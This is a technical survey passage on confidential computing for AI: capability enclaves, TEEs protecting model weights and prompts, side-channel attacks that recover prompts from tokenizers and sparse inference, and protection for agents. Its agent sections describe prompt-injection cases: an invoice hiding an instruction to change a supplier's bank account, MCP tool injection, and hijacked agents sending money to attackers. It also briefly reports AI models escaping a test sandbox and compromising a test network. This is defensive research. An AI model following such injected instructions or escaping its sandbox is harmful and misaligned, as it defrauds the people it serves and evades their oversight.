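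Capstone, from Yu, Watt and colleagues (2023), avoids the search by adding linear capabilities, which software can move but not copy, so whoever receives one knows that the previous holder no longer has it. To let an owner take memory back later, Capstone keeps a tree that records which capabilities were derived from which. In *PRISM*, Gülmez, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) object that searching this tree takes time and that Capstone needs its own compiler.

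PRISM instead gives each enclave a number, called a hue, and writes it into the enclave's capabilities. A hardware table links each hue to a block of physical memory. After the processor translates an address, it checks that the capability's hue matches the block's and that the enclave is running. Old capabilities without the hue stop working at once, wherever they are. Only a small monitor, the first software to run at boot, can assign hues or change the table.

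The monitor also measures each enclave and signs attestation reports with a device-specific key. An application enters an enclave with a single instruction, without calling the monitor. When an interrupt arrives, the monitor saves the registers in the enclave's memory and clears them before the kernel takes over, much as the processor does in SGX. Gülmez and colleagues recompiled existing SGX applications for PRISM and measured slowdowns of about 6 to 15 percent.

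PRISM's main advantage over SGX is protection inside the enclave. A buffer overflow in an SGX enclave can expose everything the enclave holds, whereas in PRISM it causes an exception that ends the enclave's execution. PRISM also cancels pointers to memory that the enclave has freed.

PRISM's defences against the kernel look weaker in one respect. Its table records which enclave owns each block of physical memory but, unlike SGX's map, doesn't record virtual addresses. A malicious kernel therefore can't redirect an enclave to memory outside it, but the table alone would not stop the kernel from swapping two pages of the same enclave.

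Customers would still have to trust the monitor, the processor and whoever controls the signing key. Gülmez and colleagues exclude side channels and physical attacks from their threat model. PRISM doesn't encrypt memory, so it offers less protection against a stolen memory module than TDX or SEV-SNP. *CHERI-Crypt* (Jackson, Jiang and Oswald, 2025) proposes adding memory encryption to a capability processor.

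None of these combined designs appears to have gone beyond a research prototype. PRISM runs in an emulator and on an FPGA, and supports only one processor core. *Caplification* (2025), later work from the Capstone group by Yu, Li and colleagues, used emulation and hardware simulation. ICENI is a commercial chip with capabilities, but the threat model of CHERIoT, on which it is based, excludes physical tampering and trusts the firmware's loader, so the chip doesn't offer a cloud customer an enclave.

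## Protecting model weights and prompts from a compromised host

Nobody sells a server-class capability processor, so shielding an AI model from the machine it runs on requires a confidential VM and a GPU in confidential mode. A user wants to keep a prompt private, the model's owner wants to keep the weights private, and an operator runs the host. One company often fills two of these roles, which changes what the hardware can protect.

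### Who gets protection from whom

Suppose an AI lab rents servers from a cloud company. A TEE hides the weights and the prompts from the cloud company's administrators. It doesn't hide the prompts from the lab, because the lab wrote the program that reads them, and a TEE doesn't limit what a program does with its input. A user who distrusts the lab also needs evidence that the program doesn't store or forward prompts.

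A lab that owns its servers is both the operator and the owner of the weights. A TEE can keep the weights from the staff who run the machines, but not from the lab itself, which has other copies. Users gain some protection if the lab publishes measurements of its software and lets outsiders inspect the code. However, the lab has physical access to the servers, so it could attach an interposer.

TEEs work best against an intruder who gains root on the host, because the intruder usually can't open the server's case and an honest operator will install firmware updates promptly.

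The hardest case for the lab is a customer who insists on running the model on their own servers. The lab then distrusts the operator, who has physical access to the machines.

| Operator | What the user gains | What the owner of the weights gains |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud company | Protection from the cloud company, but not from the lab's program | Protection from the cloud company's software and remote administrators |
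| The AI lab | Protection from the lab's staff, if outsiders can check its software | Protection from the staff who run the servers |
| Intruder with root | Protection, except from side channels and unpatched flaws | The same |
| The customer | Little, since the customer already controls the machine | Protection from the customer's software, but not from interposers |

### Canary prompts and a break-in

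Most AI services offer users only a promise of privacy. Researchers at the security company Dragos tested such promises by sending about two million prompts to widely used services over several months. Each prompt contained a unique web address and fake Amazon cloud credentials, so anyone who tried the credentials revealed that the prompt had leaked. At least three providers showed signs of a leak, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026).

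OpenRouter passes users' requests to many companies that run models. In *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), OpenRouter announced that it had dropped three of these companies and withdrawn its "Zero Data Retention" label from 125 endpoints, some only as a precaution. The label means that a provider doesn't routinely store prompts after answering them, but users can't check this themselves.

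TEEs are supposed to replace such promises with proof, but at least one provider that relies on them was apparently among the three dropped companies. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) names Phala, which runs only TEE-based services. TEE providers handle at most 0.5 percent of OpenRouter's traffic, so even one of the three is more than their share of traffic would predict, but three companies are far too small a sample to show that TEEs make a service less safe.

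Another incident that month shows more clearly how a TEE can fail to protect prompts. On 8 November, an intruder exploited a flaw in SGLang, the serving program, to run code on one of NEAR AI's servers. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) acknowledges that the intruder could have watched requests as the server processed them, including those in confidential mode. SGLang has to read prompts to answer them, so anyone who takes it over can read them too. Attestation doesn't reveal the takeover, because the measurement describes the program as it was at launch.

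### Apple's server without an outside host

SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP assume that an untrusted hypervisor runs underneath the protected program. Private Cloud Compute, which Apple described in 2024, has no outside host to exclude, because Apple builds the servers around its own chips and writes all the privileged software. Apple instead tries to prevent its own administrators from using the servers to read requests.

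The operating system has no remote login, debugging tools or general-purpose logging, and the server runs only software that Apple has signed. The server's keys are protected by a Secure Enclave, a separate security processor like the one in an iPhone. The server deletes the user's data after answering a request. It also replaces the key that encrypts the data on its disk at each restart, so anything left there becomes unreadable.

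The user's device checks the software of particular servers against Apple's public log, then encrypts each request for those servers. Another company relays the request to hide the user's internet address, so an attacker who has broken into one server can't easily steer a specific person's requests to it. Apple uses supply-chain controls to guard against physical attacks. It photographs the components in high resolution before sealing each server, and fits a switch that detects tampering.

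This design leaves little software to inspect and no hypervisor to attack, but the user relies on one company for the chip, the operating system, the building and the signatures. The public log covers only the software, so a change to the chip would not appear in it.

### Confidential VMs at Meta, Google and Anthropic

Meta's Private Processing and Google's Private AI Compute also hide the user's address behind a relay, but both use confidential VMs. Meta's service, which Trail of Bits audited, combines SEV-SNP guests with NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode.

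Google introduced its service in November 2025 to run Gemini models for features on phones. The service uses AMD's TEE for work on ordinary processors and Google's own protected environment for work on its AI chips, called TPUs. NCC Group, a security firm that reviewed the system for Google, concluded that Google had strongly limited the risk to users' data unless Google as a whole decided to expose it. The same exception applies to any lab that designs the hardware, writes the software and runs the machines.

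Anthropic published a design for confidential inference in 2025, along with a white paper written with the security company Pattern Labs. Prompts stay encrypted until a small trusted program in a protected VM decrypts them and passes them to the AI chip. A program this small is easier to check than a complete serving system. Anthropic intended the design to protect its weights as well as users' data. OpenAI has also written a white paper on private inference, and Miller reports that the company said in November 2026 that it was testing the technique.

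### Cohere's Model Vault

Cohere, a Canadian AI company, added an encrypted version of its Model Vault service in September 2026. Each customer gets a dedicated confidential VM on TDX or SEV-SNP, with an NVIDIA GPU in confidential mode. Cohere supplies the model and operates the service, while a cloud company may own the machine.

The customer's software encrypts each prompt with a key created inside the TEE. The load balancer, which distributes requests among servers, receives only the encrypted prompt. Cohere's *Security Model* lists Cohere, the cloud provider and the system that schedules the VMs among the parties that can't read prompts or answers.

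The same document is unusually specific about what the customer still has to trust:

- the processor, the GPU and their firmware
- Intel Trust Authority, the online service that checks the attestation evidence
- the process that builds the VM image and registers its measurements
- the software and policies inside the VM
- the customer's own computer

Some firmware and virtual devices from the hardware vendor and cloud platform are closed-source. Cohere points out that attestation can show these components are genuine and at a known version, but outsiders can't examine how they work. It also lists side channels, deep physical attacks, traffic patterns and shutdowns as remaining risks.

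Operators can still see which model a customer uses, when requests arrive and how many bytes they contain. Cohere's *Frequently Asked Questions About Model Vault Encrypted* adds that nobody could force Cohere to hand over prompts, because it has no readable copy. This argument is strong against a demand for past data, provided the software really keeps nothing. It is weaker against an order to change the software, since Cohere supplies both the VM image and the client program that checks it. Public code and registered measurements would make such a change easier to detect, but only if someone checks them.

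Kerner (2026) reports in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that, at launch, Cohere still planned to release the full serving software for outside inspection. Kerner also found it unclear whether verification happened once at start-up or for every request. According to the FAQ, the client checks the attestation before sending data, and each response carries a certificate for the environment that produced it, which customers can keep for an audit.

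### Two owners who distrust each other

A service can also involve two secrets with different owners. A company might specialise a public language model with a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that it wants to sell without revealing. If W₀ is one of the base model's weight matrices, the adapted model uses:

W = W₀ + (α/r)·BA

B and A are narrow matrices, r is their shared inner dimension, and α sets the strength of the adapter. An adapter with r = 16 for a W₀ with 4,096 rows and columns has about 131,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W₀, so it is quick to copy.

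*Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (Li, Ma and Yan, 2026) describes a service built for this case on Google Cloud. The client and the adapter's owner each verify the same confidential VM over separate connections. The owner then sends the VM the key that decrypts the adapter, and the client sends it the prompt. The client never receives the adapter, the owner never sees the prompt, and the cloud company sees neither.

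Both parties also need to know that the VM will run the model they agreed on. If the service checked a file and then reopened it for loading, the host could replace the file in between, so the service loads the same bytes it checked. It also confirms that the adapter has the right structure and strength, because an adapter with a strength of zero would load without changing the answers.

During testing, an automatic update changed three entries in the VM's boot menu. Intel's status for the machine was still "UpToDate", but the owner's verifier detected the change and did not release the key. Such strict checking stops unapproved software, but it also requires both parties to approve every routine update.

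The extra protection added about a quarter of a second to each request on the larger VM. But the model ran entirely on the CPU, and a confidential GPU generated answers from an 8-billion-weight model almost 37 times faster. Li and colleagues do not solve the problem of side channels.

### Letting weights leave the lab

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, recommended that labs use confidential computing to protect weights while a model runs. NVIDIA's first confidential GPUs were still new then. Confidential computing was one of many measures in the report, along with keeping fewer copies of the weights, letting fewer people access them and hardening the interfaces to the model.

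Labs now also have customers who want the weights on their own infrastructure. The confidential computing company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM) for this situation in September 2026. OPAQUE's Imran Siddique describes the WCM's purpose as protecting "the model from the customer" (quoted in Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*).

A manifest is a file that travels with the encrypted weights. It identifies them and lists the serving software and hardware evidence that the owner will accept. The model's builder and the custodian who runs the key server both sign it. The key server follows much the same steps as in any attested key release, and gives the decryption key only to a TEE that meets the manifest's conditions.

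The key server must also know in advance which manifest to apply. Otherwise an attacker could supply a different manifest that approves malicious software and is correctly signed with the attacker's own keys.

WCM adds a time limit to the permission, which the serving program must renew at set intervals. If it can't, it must stop answering and erase the key. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, Siddique warns that a status change in the software doesn't prove that the program has erased the key from memory. An expired permission also can't recover weights that somebody has already copied.

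OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel confidential servers at two cloud companies. But the example in the public version runs both sides in one ordinary program, with invented attestation evidence and a placeholder key. The 91 public tests check the protocol's logic, but they use made-up root certificates and skip the cryptographic checks on GPUs. Pogorelec notes that a builder has to test the real hardware separately.

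A more basic limit is that a signature made by an attacker with an extracted key looks the same as one from a genuine TEE. This matters most in the situation WCM addresses, where a customer has its own servers and can spend as long as it likes extracting a key with an interposer, the method used in TEE.fail. WCM can hold an honest customer to a contract and stop a remote intruder from unlocking the files, but protection against a customer determined to steal a valuable model would still depend heavily on contracts and inspections.

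### Reading prompts through the tokenizer

None of the providers above claims to eliminate side channels, and a language model's tokenizer, the program that turns a prompt into tokens, leaks a lot of information through them. It looks things up in tables, and the memory locations it reads depend directly on the user's words. The calculations inside the model, by contrast, mostly follow the same steps whatever the prompt is.

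Most current models use byte-pair encoding. The tokenizer splits each word into characters, then repeatedly joins the neighbouring pair with the highest priority in a merge table. For the word "BPE" with a space before it, written here as an underscore, one tokenizer works as follows:

1. It looks up the four characters _, B, P and E.
2. It looks up the pairs _B, BP and PE in the merge table. The first has the highest priority, so it joins _ and B.
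3. It looks up the pairs that now remain, and joins P and E.
4. It finds no rule for joining _B to PE, and outputs two tokens.

An observer who knows where each table entry is can follow these steps from the addresses alone. The observer infers which pair the tokenizer joined from the next set of lookups. If _B appears there as a unit, the first join must have been _ and B. Memory encryption doesn't prevent this, because the observer never needs to read the contents.

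TDXRay demonstrates this attack on an unmodified confidential VM on Intel TDX. The attacker controls the host and can identify each 64-byte block that the guest uses by combining page blocking with cache measurements. The tokenizer places its tables at random when it starts, so the attacker first sends its own prompts to find where the entries are. These locations remain valid until the serving program restarts.

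The abstract of *TDXRay* reports that the attacker can then recover another user's prompt from a single run. *OTRO* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the recovered text was over 90 percent similar to the original across several model families. Running the GPU in confidential mode does not prevent this, because the tokenizer normally runs on the CPU.

Answers leak in a similar way, because a program has to turn the model's output numbers back into text. Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues (2026), in *Detokenization Leaks*, exploited this on personal computers without a TEE. Their attacker was an ordinary program with no special privileges, running on the same processor core as the model's software. Its measurements were noisier than a malicious host's would be, and many tokens looked alike, so the researchers trained a language model to work out the most plausible text. They recovered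 the meaning of answers, including some from OpenClaw, a popular AI agent.

### Hiding the lookups

Oblivious RAM, which hides the memory locations a program uses, is the obvious defence. TDXRay found that a common tree-based version made the tokenizer 53 to 369 times slower. Lee and colleagues tuned the approach and still measured a slowdown of 19.3 times. Users waited 3.1 times as long on average for the first word of an answer, and 5.1 times as long in the worst case. Moving the tokenizer to the GPU, where the host can't watch its memory accesses, made it 632 times slower, because GPUs are bad at work in which each step depends on the last.

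Lee and colleagues therefore started from square-root ORAM, an older method that shuffles a table of N entries and √N dummy entries together in a secret order. The program keeps recently used entries in a small private store and scans the whole store at every lookup. If the entry it needs is there, the program reads an unused dummy from the main table, so the host always sees one read from a location it hasn't seen used before.

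After √N lookups the dummies could run out, so the program has to reshuffle everything, which takes work proportional to N log² N. For a table with a million entries, the program would have to reshuffle every 1,000 lookups, so it would stall repeatedly while processing a long prompt. Each reshuffle would take about 400 million steps, ignoring constant factors.

A tokenizer's tables never change, so OTRO can avoid the stalls by keeping several copies of them, each in a different secret order. While one copy serves lookups, OTRO can reshuffle another in the background. It also uses a larger private store, so each copy lasts longer between reshuffles, and it splits long prompts so that the GPU can start on the first part while the CPU prepares the next.

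| Method | Reported cost |
|---|---|
| Tree-based ORAM, as tried by the TDXRay team | Tokenizer 53–369 times slower |
| Tree-based ORAM, tuned | Tokenizer 19.3 times slower; first word 3.1 times later on average |
| Tokenizer on the GPU | 632 times slower |
| OTRO | No added delay before the first word on three of four models, at production-scale prompt lengths |

The team tested OTRO in a TDX guest with an H100. Its overhead is mainly the memory for the extra copies and the processor time for reshuffling them. The host can still learn the length of a prompt, though a service can partly hide this by padding prompts to a few standard sizes. Given these results, speed is no longer a good reason to leave the tokenizer unprotected. But OTRO is a research system, so a provider would have to add it to its serving software and have customers approve the new attestation measurement.

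### Neurons that the program skips

Protecting the tokenizer doesn't protect every later step. In some models, most neurons in a layer output zero for any given token. Serving software can save time by not loading the weights that would only multiply those zeros, but which weights it loads then depends on the text.

*SparSEEty* (Jo, Park and colleagues, 2026) attacks PowerInfer, a serving program that uses this shortcut, running inside a TDX guest without a GPU. The attacker controls the host and has the base model's weights, which is realistic when the service runs a public model. The attacker doesn't need permission to query the service.

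The host supplies the guest's disk, so it can see when the guest loads the weights and which memory pages fill soon afterwards. The host then uses page faults to learn which neurons are active for each token. It was enough to watch 100 neurons in the first layer, less than 0.03 percent of the total.

The result is a string of ones and zeros for each token, and several tokens can give the same string. The attacker therefore runs their own copy of the model on the text recovered so far and tries the most likely next tokens first, until one gives the observed string. The recovered prompts and answers scored above 0.95 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with the original text where 1 is a perfect match. The guest slowed by only 3.7 to 7.2 percent, which an owner might not notice.

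A private LoRA adapter did not stop the attack, although the attacker then had to watch 400 neurons. Turning off the shortcut would remove this leak but slow down answers. The attack doesn't apply to a model that runs entirely on a GPU and always uses all its weights. Jo and colleagues see a wider conflict between efficiency and privacy, since many methods speed up a model by skipping whatever a particular input doesn't need.

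### Weights and inputs from ciphertext

TDXRay and SparSEEty steal text. *HyperTheft* (2024) targets a neural network's weights, and *CipherSteal* (2025), by much the same group, targets its inputs. The latter two exploit deterministic encryption, under which the pattern of repeated and changed ciphertext as the network runs depends on its weights and the data it is processing.

These patterns reveal much less about a neural network than about a cryptographic key, so the researchers trained other neural networks to infer the missing information. HyperTheft's network produces weights that do the same job as the victim model's, though the individual numbers differ. CipherSteal recovered images and videos that looked the same as the originals, which the researchers could then use to train a copy of the victim model.

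These experiments used CPUs and networks far smaller than today's leading language models, so they don't show that anyone could recover hundreds of billions of weights from a GPU. The host also needs to read the ciphertext, which on TDX and AMD's newest processors would take an interposer. For large models, the more practical danger is that an attacker steals the decryption key and decrypts the whole weight file at once.

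### Theft without breaking the hardware

Even a flawless TEE would leave several ways to steal a model. One is distillation, in which someone with access to the model collects a large number of its answers and trains another model to imitate them. The copy may be weaker than the original, but making it doesn't require the weights. Queries can sometimes recover actual weights too. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues extracted the final layer of two small OpenAI models through the public interface for less than $20.

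Private inference makes it harder to catch a customer who is copying a model by systematically collecting its answers, because a lab that can't read prompts has to rely on account details and the amount of traffic. Any other misuse that a lab would normally detect by reading prompts also becomes harder to catch, unless the lab puts an automated check inside the TEE and users accept it.

An insider could also steal the weights through a software update, by adding a function that exports them and getting the new version approved. The key server would then release the key as usual. The Agentic AI Foundation article advises reviewing the serving software for such functions before approving it. A thief who stole the keys that the builder and custodian use to sign manifests could get the key server to accept a manifest that approves the thief's own software. Requiring several people to review each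 update and approve each new manifest would make both attacks harder.

Finally, copies of the weights exist outside the TEE, because a lab has to train the model, test it, back it up and send it to data centres, and researchers want to experiment with it. A thief will look for the least protected copy. Prompts have the same problem. TrustList's *Together AI says a leaked credential exposed stored prompt samples* describes how an AI coding agent published a credential by mistake. An outsider used it to download saved prompts and then tried to use the secrets they contained. Protecting the running model could not have secured these samples, because Together AI stored them elsewhere.

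Because model weights are so large, their owner can slow their theft by limiting how fast data leaves the network that holds them. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up a terabyte. At 10 megabytes a second, copying them out takes nearly 28 hours, which gives staff time to notice. Anthropic announced limits of this kind in 2025. They work even after an intruder has defeated the TEE, but they don't protect prompts, which are small enough to be copied out unnoticed.

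## Agent workloads inside protected environments

An AI agent uses a language model to choose actions as well as to write text. It calls a tool, such as a mail server or a bank's payment service, adds the result to its conversation and has the model choose the next action. A TEE around an agent must therefore protect more than prompts and weights, and the program inside it can do more damage than one that only generates text.

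### What an agent adds

*When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of confidential computing for agents, contrasts ordinary cloud services, which run fixed code, with agents, which decide what to do from the text they read. An agent also keeps memories between sessions, holds passwords and access tokens, and may write and run code. When it passes work to another agent, the user's original instructions are carried forward only as text, which each agent can misread or change. Attestation can establish which code runs at each stage, but not whether the final action is still one the user wanted.

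The survey considers four attackers: an outsider who plants malicious text, another tenant on the same machine, the machine's operator, and a compromised fellow agent. Confidential computing mainly protects against the operator, and most of the evidence for it comes from plain model inference. Of the seven systems that Forough and colleagues compare, two directly protect tool calls, one directly protects an agent's memory, and none fully deals with replayed data or side channels.

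In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that AI models had compromised a hardened test network, which is a good reason to plan for compromised hosts.

### Reading an invoice and paying it

Suppose a small firm's agent reads suppliers' invoices and pays them. The agent and its model run on a cloud company's machine, in a confidential VM with a GPU in confidential mode. The agent's encrypted connections to the mail server and the bank end inside the VM.

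| Step | Inside the TEE | What leaves it | What the host can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The VM attests itself and receives the mail and bank credentials | The credentials | The attestation report | Refuse to run the VM |
| 2. The agent fetches an invoice | The readable message | An encrypted request | See when mail arrives and roughly how much; delay or drop it |
| 3. The model reads the invoice and chooses an action | The prompt, weights and answer | Encrypted traffic to the GPU | Infer some of the text through side channels |
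| 4. The agent checks its record of past payments | The readable record | An encrypted copy on the host's disk | Supply an older copy |
| 5. The agent orders the payment | The bank credential | The order, which the bank can read | See a connection to the bank; delay or drop the order or the reply |
| 6. The agent updates its record | The new entry | An encrypted copy | Delete it |

The host can't read the bank credential, change the amount or forge the bank's reply, but it can still cause a double payment. If the agent paid the invoice on Monday and the host restores Sunday's record on Tuesday, the old record decrypts correctly and shows the invoice as unpaid. This is the freshness problem again, but on disk the host doesn't need an interposer. The host could also cause a double payment by dropping the bank's confirmation, because the agent might send the order again. The bank can prevent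 double payments if every order carries a unique number.

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a system that runs agents in an SEV-SNP guest. Omega numbers each saved entry using a trusted counter, so it can detect a restored old copy by its wrong number.

Encryption also leaves the pattern of activity visible. The host may learn which services the agent contacts, how many rounds a task takes and which other agents are involved. If the firm uses an outside company's model instead of running its own, the third step runs outside the TEE and that company can read every invoice.

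### Which agent is acting, and which model answered

A VM's measurement covers its boot image, but an agent's behaviour also depends on its model, any adapter, its instructions and the rules for its tools. Omega measures these parts and combines them into one attested identity, which users and other agents can check. To save time, it measures the platform once and adds only what is new. In tests, attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 seconds and the agent 1.6 seconds. Attesting each request's input and output added about 0.2 seconds.

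Omega runs many agents in one VM because each separate confidential VM took about 18 seconds to start. Its design isolates the agents from Omega's trusted software by running them at a lower SEV-SNP privilege level, but the prototype lacked this separation. Bodea and colleagues also tested the prototype without the measured start-up that the design relies on. Their results therefore show that the approach is fast, but they don't establish whether the isolation holds.

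Agents in separate VMs normally have to encrypt everything they exchange. The survey describes CAEC, a design for Arm CCA in which two protected VMs attest each other and then share memory. Sharing data this way took up to 209 times fewer processor cycles than encrypted sharing. SEV-SNP can't support this kind of shared memory without new hardware, because each VM has its own encryption key.

A key server can release the bank credential only to an agent with the right measurement, just as it would release the key to a model's weights. The firm must then decide which part of the agent holds the credential. If it appears in the model's conversation, the model can repeat it to someone else. In *SecureClaw* (2026), the agent receives only reference numbers for protected data, and a separate executor makes all calls that have outside effects. Before making each call, the executor checks that it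 matches a recent, unused approval.

A VM's launch measurement doesn't prove which model produced an answer. The VM may hold several models, and a provider could save money by sending some requests to a smaller one without changing the measurement. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes modifying the serving program so that a monitor in the VM's firmware checks nearly every memory write. The monitor keeps a flag that starts at 1 and drops to 0 if, for instance, code belonging to another model writes to the output. A TDX report then covers the input, the output and the flag. Requests took 1.07 times as long for decision trees and 2.13 times as long for simple neural networks. Both are far smaller than a language model, so these figures are a poor guide to the slowdown for an agent.

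Developers can also prove that a particular safety filter ran. Jin, Duan and colleagues ran the OpenClaw agent in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which rely on Amazon's own hypervisor for isolation (*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, 2026). The enclave signs a statement that a named public filter was part of the program that produced a response. Generating responses and running the filters took 25 to 38 percent longer than without the enclave. The language model ran outside the enclave.

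One of the filters caught only 54 percent of unsafe content in these tests. A dishonest developer can also study the public filter and design an agent to get past it. Jin and colleagues therefore warn against presenting the proof as a proof of safety.

### Instructions hidden in the mail

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in text that an agent will read. An invoice might contain a line telling any AI assistant to change the supplier's bank account. The message arrives over a permitted connection, the TEE decrypts it as intended, and the agent runs the code that the firm approved. Every attestation check still passes, because a measurement identifies only which agent was loaded, not how it will respond to an email. Keeping data secret from the host doesn't help either, since a hijacked agent can send the data out through its own tools. Forough and colleagues cite EchoLeak,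 a 2025 flaw that let a single email make Microsoft Copilot leak sensitive data without any action by the user.

Alhindi (2026), in *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, tested almost exactly this invoice attack on a team of five agents. In 40 runs, the hidden note reached the coordinating agent 23 times, and the coordinator changed the supplier's account details in 7. No money went to the wrong account, because the team had already approved each invoice with the old details, but the next payment would have gone to the new account.

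Alhindi had checked the team in advance against Meta's Rule of Two. Under this rule, no single agent should combine exposure to untrusted text, access to private data, and the power to change something or send something out. Each agent passed on its own. But agents pass text to each other, so Alhindi also traced where text could travel. If R(U) is the set of agents that untrusted text can reach, and R(P) the set that private data can reach, the team breaks the rule when

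some agent in R(U) ∩ R(P) can change something or send something out.

Four of the five agents met this condition. Alhindi then replaced the agent that read the mail with a small program, with no language model, that extracts only the invoice number, order number, total and supplier. The note reached no agent in another 40 runs. This works for invoices because the team needs only those four fields, but an agent that summarises customers' letters has to read the letters themselves.

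Omega instead checks each tool call against a written policy, such as a list of permitted email addresses. Five types of injection attack succeeded 90 to 100 percent of the time without policies and never with them, though blocking one type depended on the user refusing to confirm the action. Bodea and colleagues wrote both the attacks and the matching policies, and they used simulated tools. The test therefore shows that Omega enforces its policies, but not that a firm could write policies for attacks it hasn't foreseen. The test also didn't cover tool impersonation, although the survey cites it as evidence that attackers can easily impersonate tools when there is no attestation.

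Tools can also inject instructions. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which lets a tool's server send the model text that looks as if the user wrote it. *Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) tested 847 attack scenarios on models from 2024. Attacks succeeded 52.8 percent of the time through MCP, compared with 26.4 percent when the same tools were connected directly. The paper's extension to MCP, AttestMCP, cut the rate to 12.4 percent by authenticating messages and asking the user before data moves between tools. The survey lists AttestMCP as backed by a TEE, but the design uses ordinary certificates and message authentication codes, so the lower rate isn't evidence that TEE hardware prevents these attacks.

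### Protecting everything else from the agent

A TEE keeps the host out of the agent's memory but does much less to protect other systems from the agent. The hypervisor can limit a confidential VM's devices and network access, as it can for any guest, but it can't see what the programs inside are doing. If the agent writes a program and runs it inside the VM with the agent's own privileges, that program can read the agent's credentials and memory. The survey cites a finding that more than 75 percent of malicious shell commands succeeded against agents without a sandbox.

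*A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (2025) describes several kinds of sandbox for generated code. Some intercept the code's requests to the kernel, while others run it in its own small VM or as WebAssembly, a restricted format originally designed for web browsers. Sandboxes can fail too. Alhindi reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment through a flaw in the software that controlled its only connection to the outside.

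Alhindi's alternative is seL4, a small operating system kernel with a mathematical proof of correctness for certain configurations. Like CHERI, seL4 controls access through capabilities, but the kernel stores these references itself, so they work on ordinary processors. Each agent and each tool runs in a separate domain, and an agent can use only the functions it was given.

On AgentDojo, a standard set of prompt injection tests, giving agents only the functions they needed for each task cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 48 percent to 7 percent. Even when a script took full control of the agent, the kernel stopped 73 percent of attacks. Every attack that succeeded used permitted functions, often `send_money` with the attacker as the recipient. When there was no attack, agents completed 58 percent of tasks with the limits and 68 percent without them, a difference that was not statistically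 significant.

These figures are probably close to a best case, because Alhindi took each list of permitted functions from the benchmark's solutions. The tests also used one older model, GPT-4o mini, and an emulated computer in a configuration that seL4's proofs don't cover.

### CHERI compartments for tools and generated code

CHERI could enforce similar boundaries within a single program, for example by preventing the library that opens attachments from accessing the bank credential. This would be most useful for tools written in C or C++.

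The case for using CHERI to isolate agent-generated code is weaker. Agents often write Python or JavaScript, which run in an interpreter. CHERI can put the whole interpreter in a compartment, but it can't by itself separate two scripts running in the same interpreter. On a server, the kernel would also have to restrict the code's access to files and the network. Calls between compartments are fast, but an agent gains little from this because it spends far longer waiting for its model. Separate processes or small VMs may be good enough.

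No published work appears to test CHERI with an AI agent. Researchers have tried compartments on ordinary software, such as the network stack in *Enabling Security on the Edge* (2025). The most relevant result comes from *A Security Analysis of CheriBSD and Morello Linux*, which assumed that an attacker could run any code inside a library with few rights, as malicious generated code could in a compartment. The attacker escaped and took a private key from the main program. Alhindi cites studies in which developers understood CHERI's capabilities in principle but struggled to write working code with them.

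For now, a firm would have to put a conventional sandbox inside the confidential VM or run generated code in a second VM that holds no credentials. CHERI might later strengthen either arrangement, but no compartment can detect that a permitted payment is going to the wrong person.

### Inspecting a closed environment

An operator who can't read a confidential VM's memory can't easily tell whether the agent inside is paying invoices or attacking another company, and neither can regulators or customers. One proposal is to record the agent's actions inside the TEE and have the hardware sign the record.

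Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026), in *KNOX*, designed such a system for regulators who want to test a company's agent without receiving its weights. It runs on Intel TDX with an NVIDIA H100:

1. Before the agent reads anything untrusted, a planning model turns the user's request into an ordered list of expected tool calls.
2. A monitor inside the VM compares each call with the next one on the list, and blocks it if the tool, its inputs or the order differs.
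3. For actions covered by privacy law, another language model judges whether the call complies.
4. The monitor records the call and its decision in a log.
5. A TDX attestation report covers the finished log.

The log is a chain of hashes. If mᵢ is the hash of entry i, the monitor calculates

cᵢ = H(cᵢ₋₁ ‖ i ‖ mᵢ)

so changing, removing or reordering any entry changes the final value, which the report contains. Several regulators can check the same log independently. Duddu and colleagues put the overhead below 1 percent, using tools that returned placeholder answers.

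The strict plan would be awkward for the invoice agent, which can't determine the payment amount until it has read the invoice. KNOX also limits which kernel services and files the agent may use, but the attestation report doesn't directly show that these limits are in force. If the host shuts down the VM during a run, the unfinished log is lost. Omega loses less because it saves encrypted log entries to disk as the agent works.

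Both systems exclude physical attacks from their threat models, so an attacker who used one to steal an attestation key could sign a false log. *AI Identity* (2026) points out that neither attestation nor an audit trail can establish that an agent's intent was legitimate. Even a genuine log would record a payment to a fraudster as a permitted call by an approved agent.

A useful log also has to include details such as the recipient of each payment, so whoever inspects it sees some of the data the TEE was meant to hide. Duddu and colleagues suggest that regulators could set a limit on the share of actions the monitor blocks. A monitor could report only that share to the operator and keep the full log for the customer, if both had agreed to this rule and checked that the measured code follows it.
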